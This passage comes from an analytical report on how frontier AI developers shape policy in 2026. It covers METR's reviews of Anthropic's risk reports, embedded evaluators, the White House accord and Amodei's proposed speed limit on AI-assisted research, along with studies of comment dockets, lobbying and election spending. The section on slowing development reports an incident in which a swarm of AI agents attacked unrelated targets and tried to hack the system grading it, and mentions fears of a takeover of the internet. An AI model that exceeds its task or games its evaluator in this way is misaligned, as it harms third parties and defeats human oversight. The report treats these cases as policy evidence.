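The exact figure matters because one threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, so an outsider checking it for false statements would probably have found none, and only someone who had read the private version could see how much uncertainty the company had left out.

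METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Karnofsky described this danger in 2022, though a company guarding ordinary trade secrets would give the same reason. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't repeat the reasoning. METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't reanalyse that evidence as they did the data from the Active Site trial, where they reached a different view of why novices had failed.

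### Who pays, and who can stop a model

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic funds the evaluation directly, although the company says pooled or government money would be better. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice because Anthropic pays it for the evaluation and it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

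*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

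Anthropic's outside evaluators can't stop a training run or a release, so their power comes mainly from what they publish. In its November reports, METR publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented its own research, which is some evidence that METR isn't too friendly with the company to criticise it. A harder test would be whether METR would publish a finding that threatened an important launch.

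Giving outside evaluators more access also creates a security risk. METR had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. An evaluator with the same access to unreleased models as a developer's employee would be a more attractive target.

Sam Altman also pledged employee-level access at OpenAI on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are good choices but have less access than Altman pledged. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, within limits agreed with OpenAI. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

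OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under these terms, an evaluator who heard from staff that executives had ignored a warning might have to leave the warning itself out of the report.

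### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
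2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord goes further than the 2023 voluntary commitments, in which companies promised some outside testing of their models. An outsider would now also examine a company's controls and report to its board.

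But the accord is only one page long, so a company has a lot of room to decide what the layers mean in practice. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors fulfil the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though he thinks they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. If he is right on both points, the accord requires less than OpenAI had already promised in public.

The signatories disagree about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but a legislator who opposes regulation can now argue that the companies have dealt with the problem themselves. That would be what Yew and Judge call regulatory backburning, even if every company keeps its word.

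The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and in September OpenAI called for technical standards led by the United States. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so setting them would help. But somebody also needs the power to act on a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators could not block a release under a governance plan OpenAI published earlier in the year. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after that plan, would let the government block a release.

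### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its performance. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

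His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments, especially China's. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. The table pairs each principle, as summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, with the closest thing Anthropic already does voluntarily.

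| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | A pause in the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
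| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at each company | METR and Accenture |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

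Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. His position on state laws is much stricter than the leaked draft's. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on state law and liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The speed limit is the newest idea. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work can start at once. If the new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the old one, the company would lose about a week, because 14 days of work with the old model would take seven with the new one. Under the proposed law, it would lose 30 to 45 days.

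If the new model made researchers only 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company's research back by little more than a day. The setback would grow as AI contributed more to research. If each new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, the rule would also limit improvement to 26 rounds a year, compared with four to six under the proposed law.

Anthropic's training delay will probably set the company back by more than the short wait itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until January at the earliest. According to Parekh, the company wants to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical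 staff are also moving to safety and security work. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic hasn't promised to keep them.

### Would pacing create a cartel?

Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Critics of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, such as the one associated with a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, warn that it would let the companies form a cartel. These critics include Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and the conservative commentator Erick Erickson.

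There is a good economic reason to worry about agreements to slow AI development: the developers could gain from them even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two developers each spend an extra $10 billion a year trying to overtake the other, and neither succeeds. If they agree to stop, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its customers, who get worse models than competition would have given them.

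Parekh recounts that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's first essay within hours. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of his second essay. These reactions are weak evidence of a cartel. One would expect both from a cartel, but sincerely frightened competitors would also agree quickly, and investors may have welcomed a lower risk of disaster.

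A law that set the waiting period would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying Congress and wouldn't have to agree on anything with its competitors. The cartel charge is therefore stronger against the industry coordination Amodei proposed in September than against the legal speed limit he wants. If Congress passed an antitrust exemption, it could let companies share evidence of dangerous behaviour without letting them discuss prices or release dates.

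### Is the plan too weak?

Other critics, including the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, think the plan would slow AI too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

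Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days at most. That falls far short of Amodei's goal, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which would reach the lower end of Amodei's range only if researchers made no progress with older models in the meantime.

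Amodei has a reason to do less alone than he wants the law to require. He notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose its lead. The 14-day wait shows that Anthropic can follow such a rule, but legislators will learn little from it about the disadvantages of a 90-day wait.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's example pulls competitors towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top, and that this works best when Anthropic is at the front. Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that competing at the front also makes the others go faster, and that even the best practices on offer are "woefully inadequate". Waiting longer would help only if companies used the time to solve problems they know how to solve.

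Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Critics like Häggström think the time to stop has already come, so they disagree with him mostly about how great the danger is.

### Who loses if everyone has to wait

A compulsory wait would probably hurt the leading developer most, because that developer would have the better model first but be unable to use it for research, while a company further behind could keep working with its existing models. If Anthropic is in the lead, the speed limit is therefore an odd way to hold back rivals. A company slightly behind would have more to gain from proposing it.

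Customers would also lose, because they would get better models later, including models that could speed up medical research. This is the harm that the cartel critics have in mind, and the delay would be justified only if the extra time made AI much safer. Evaluators would have to see how companies used that time, because otherwise the public could wait longer for models that were no safer.

Smaller developers such as Cohere would be exempt until they got close to the frontier, and could use the waiting period to catch up. They would then need evaluators, risk assessments and enough safety research to match their models' capabilities. Anthropic or Google could meet those requirements much more easily than a newcomer could, so the requirements are more likely than the waiting period to protect the largest companies.

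A law that delayed American companies wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a one-year delay could erase their lead. He therefore also wants tighter chip controls. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far less than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

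### The five questions

The developers supplied evidence of risk in their incident disclosures and draft standards in OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's five principles. They also gave political backing to new laws. The incident disclosures were the most persuasive of these contributions because they described the companies' own failures.

METR was able to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts, which no outsider had publicly done in the earlier cases. Readers could see METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence, and Apollo's work at OpenAI has similar limits. Anthropic and OpenAI can each end their arrangement if they don't like the results.

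Neither the accord nor Anthropic's waiting period is legally binding. A law based on the five principles would bind the few companies at or near the frontier and delay their customers' access to better models.

Government action changed very little. Seventeen days after Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators, the president signed an agreement calling for companies to arrange outside audits themselves. Congress has enacted none of the five principles.

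Some response would have come without Amodei's essays, because the hacking incidents had alarmed governments. METR's president testified to the Senate about the incidents the day after the accord. Embedded evaluation is the measure most likely to have depended on the essays. Anthropic seems to have influenced OpenAI, its main competitor, more than it influenced the law. Altman made his pledge on the same day as Amodei, and OpenAI had outside assessors under contract by mid-November.

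## What studies and spending records show about developers' influence

The eight cases attracted attention because they led to a law, an order or a public fight, so they can't show how often developers get what they want. Researchers have tried to measure industry influence more broadly by counting companies' submissions to regulators, interviewing experts and coding news reports. Public records also show how much companies spend on lobbying and elections. Most of this evidence is about attempts at influence, and much less is about whether those attempts changed a law.

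### What companies tell agencies in public

Before issuing a regulation, a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider them. If companies gain influence by overwhelming agencies with material, as Wagner's account of information capture suggests, the public files of these comments are the easiest place to see it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 40 regulatory files, called dockets, on AI. Some were for proposed rules and others for requests for information. The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments, most of them very short. Removing the short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns left 2,664. The researchers used language models to find every source each comment cited, and sorted the sources and commenters into types.

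Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil-society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. According to the researchers' statistical model, a business would have to write nearly twice as much as a civil-society group to cite as many sources.

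Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did. Companies may be leaving the formal argument to their trade associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate what the industry supplies.

The commenters who cited their own work most came from several kinds of organisation, though the researchers had expected businesses to do so unusually often. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The ten businesses aren't named in the published results, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic is among them.

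The paper's figures conflict with the statement in its discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities. But about 64% of that work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

These findings are good evidence against the idea that companies capture AI regulation mainly by filling public dockets with studies. They are weaker evidence that companies lack an information advantage, because Tran and colleagues counted citations. A developer may describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, yet a regulator could rely on that description far more than on 20 public references. The "business" category also covers every kind of company, and most have never trained a frontier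 model.

### What never reaches a docket

Developers in the earlier cases rarely relied on public comments. Anthropic briefed officials privately and shared its draft bill with a few congressional offices. Congress can pass a law, and the president can sign an executive order, without collecting public comments, so a study of comment dockets would not include these contacts.

Chip controls are the main exception, because the Commerce Department writes them as regulations. Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule is the kind of document the researchers were looking for, though it did not save the rule. But even chip controls can take effect before the department has considered any comments on them. It issued its remote-access rule of November 2026 this way, as an interim final rule.

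Private briefings could be a much stronger route to information capture, or officials could be discounting most of what they hear. To find out, a researcher would need to know which officials met which developers, what the developers showed them and what the officials believed beforehand. Governments could provide some of this information by publishing a log of developers' briefings with a short description of the evidence, even if they kept the evidence secret.

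### How often comments change rules

Research on rulemaking in general gives some idea of what to expect. Alexander Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the results, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court while still deciding for themselves.

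A company whose comment is discussed in a final rule therefore can't assume that the comment changed anything. In the remaining third, the agency may already have been planning the change or may have heard the same request from 50 other people, so that share doesn't measure influence either.

Other research on rulemaking is divided. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, using more data, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Computer comparisons of large numbers of requests with final rules have found weak associations at best. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, a preference that would favour whoever has the data.

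These findings may not carry over to AI. The Environmental Protection Agency has its own scientists and decades of experience, while a small, new body like CAISI might defer more readily to a developer's technical claims. Tran and colleagues could not test this, because many of the proposals they studied haven't led to a regulation. Comparing Anthropic's SB 1047 letter with the final bill shows what such a test could look like, but the comparison covers one company and one bill, and it was possible only because the letter was public.

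### What experts and news reports add

Interviews can reveal private lobbying that dockets don't record. In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how industry influences AI policy, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports how many of them named each channel of influence.

| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems officials work on | 15 |
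| Advocacy | Trying to persuade officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials can learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

Agenda-setting, the most commonly named channel of influence, is also the hardest to detect in the text of a law. Researchers can compare two versions of a bill, but when a bill was never written because officials were busy with a different problem, there is no text to compare. The cases contain a few hints of agenda-setting, such as the overlap between the EU code's list of risks and developers' own frameworks.

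These numbers measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how strong the channel is. An expert who named advocacy may have thought it rarely worked. Seventeen people is also a small group, and several could have been drawing on the same few well-known episodes.

The Dublin group AIAL counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, but that count depends heavily on how it chose the articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection its researchers had built of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each of which included a global AI summit. From 24,629 search results, the researchers kept Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulation" in the title, removed those that looked irrelevant and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

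Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the first set but only 3% of those in the second. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. Because these shares depend on the mix of articles, they can't show how common the tactics are. Reuters journalists may also mention lobbying only when it is unusual enough to be news.

The labels also involved a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, choosing exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 articles and none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This corrects careless mistakes, but another pair might still choose different labels.

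AIAL says its results can't show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation. The study is useful as a catalogue of 27 tactics to look for, including some absent from the cases, such as sponsoring academic conferences. It is a poor guide to companies that ask for rules. About half the articles contained an argument justifying industry influence. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, is close to the opposite of what Anthropic tells legislators.

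### Federal lobbying in 2026

Spending records are more precise. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives each company's federal lobbying spending for April to June. The figures for January to March come from Fortune (2026) and, for Nvidia and OpenAI, from the campaign group Tech Oversight.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
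|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The 22% rise implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table adds up to $4.4 million, so the two organisations must be counting differently. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is almost exactly the same as a year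 earlier.

Much of the lobbying money has little to do with frontier AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, children's safety and online content. Federal disclosures list the subjects a company raised and the offices it contacted, but not what it asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic lobbied both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The disclosure does not show whether Anthropic wanted a given safety standard to be stricter or looser. The federal figures also exclude lobbying of the state legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, which passed the main laws on frontier AI.

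The sums are small for these companies. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic took in as much money in about half an hour as its lobbying budget for the first half of the year.

### The election money

Developers and their leaders have put far more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The donors it names include OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, Anthropic, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

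Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI regulation, but by September it had spent little of the money. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, of which Leading the Future is the best known, aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

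The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly.

Lasher's win doesn't show that Leading the Future's money beat Anthropic's, or that voters rejected AI regulation. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and a single race can't show what would have happened without the advertising. The result may matter more for its effect on other politicians. A legislator considering a safety bill now knows that it could draw a very expensive opposing campaign, and may drop the idea even if the attacks on Bores changed hardly any votes. That effect wouldn't appear in spending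 records or in the text of any bill.

### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Lobbying spending is an unreliable measure of influence, since companies often spend more because they are in trouble. Anthropic more than quadrupled its lobbying spending in the year to early 2026, a period that Fortune describes as defined by the company's rocky relationship with the White House. It then spent a record amount between April and June, but in June the government issued the directive that took its two newest models offline.

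Opposing efforts can also cancel out. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing. One company spends $10 million and raises the chance to 60%, and a competitor spends $10 million and brings it back to 50%. The records would show $20 million of spending that left the bill's chances unchanged, although each company would have been worse off if it alone had spent nothing.

When policy matches what big spenders want, the match may be coincidental or temporary. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article, notes that recent national policy mirrored the interests of the companies that spent the most. It mentions Nvidia, which raised its lobbying budget to $4.9 million and wanted to sell advanced chips to China. The company got permission to sell the H200 there, but less than a year later, while it was still lobbying heavily, the administration restricted remote access to its chips. OpenAI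 and Google also failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

Spending is still worth tracking because it shows which decisions a company cares about and when its interest began. It can also reveal a gap between public statements and private priorities. OpenAI supported Illinois's audit law in 2026 and asked California to strengthen SB 53, while a super PAC linked to the company was attacking a sponsor of New York's law. OpenAI could argue that it wants some state laws and not others, or that the super PAC makes its own decisions. A legislator relying on OpenAI's support would want to ask which explanation applies.

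### More than one industry interest

Anthropic's $40 million shows that some of the money supports regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The total of over $180 million includes donations that paid for opposing campaigns, so it measures how much the industry cares about the election but not how hard it is pushing in any one direction.

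Stigler's theory works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing from the government. AI companies disagree about state laws, chip exports and openly released models. Anyone who alleges capture in one of these disputes has to identify which company captured the policy and at whose expense.

The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic makes both companies easier to check. OpenAI has a strong reason to find the flaws in a bill that would favour Anthropic, and Anthropic to point out when a proposal from OpenAI would achieve nothing. But the disagreement doesn't prove that Anthropic is acting for the public. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the *New York Post* that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors", and two companies that each wanted to hinder the other would also fund opposite sides.

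Opposed spending by AI companies gives officials little protection where the companies' interests coincide. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep developing more powerful models, and both would like federal rules to replace at least some state ones. Neither has a reason to fund arguments for stopping that development altogether, or to tell legislators that the tests both companies rely on are weaker than they look. On those subjects, officials need evidence from people whom neither company pays.
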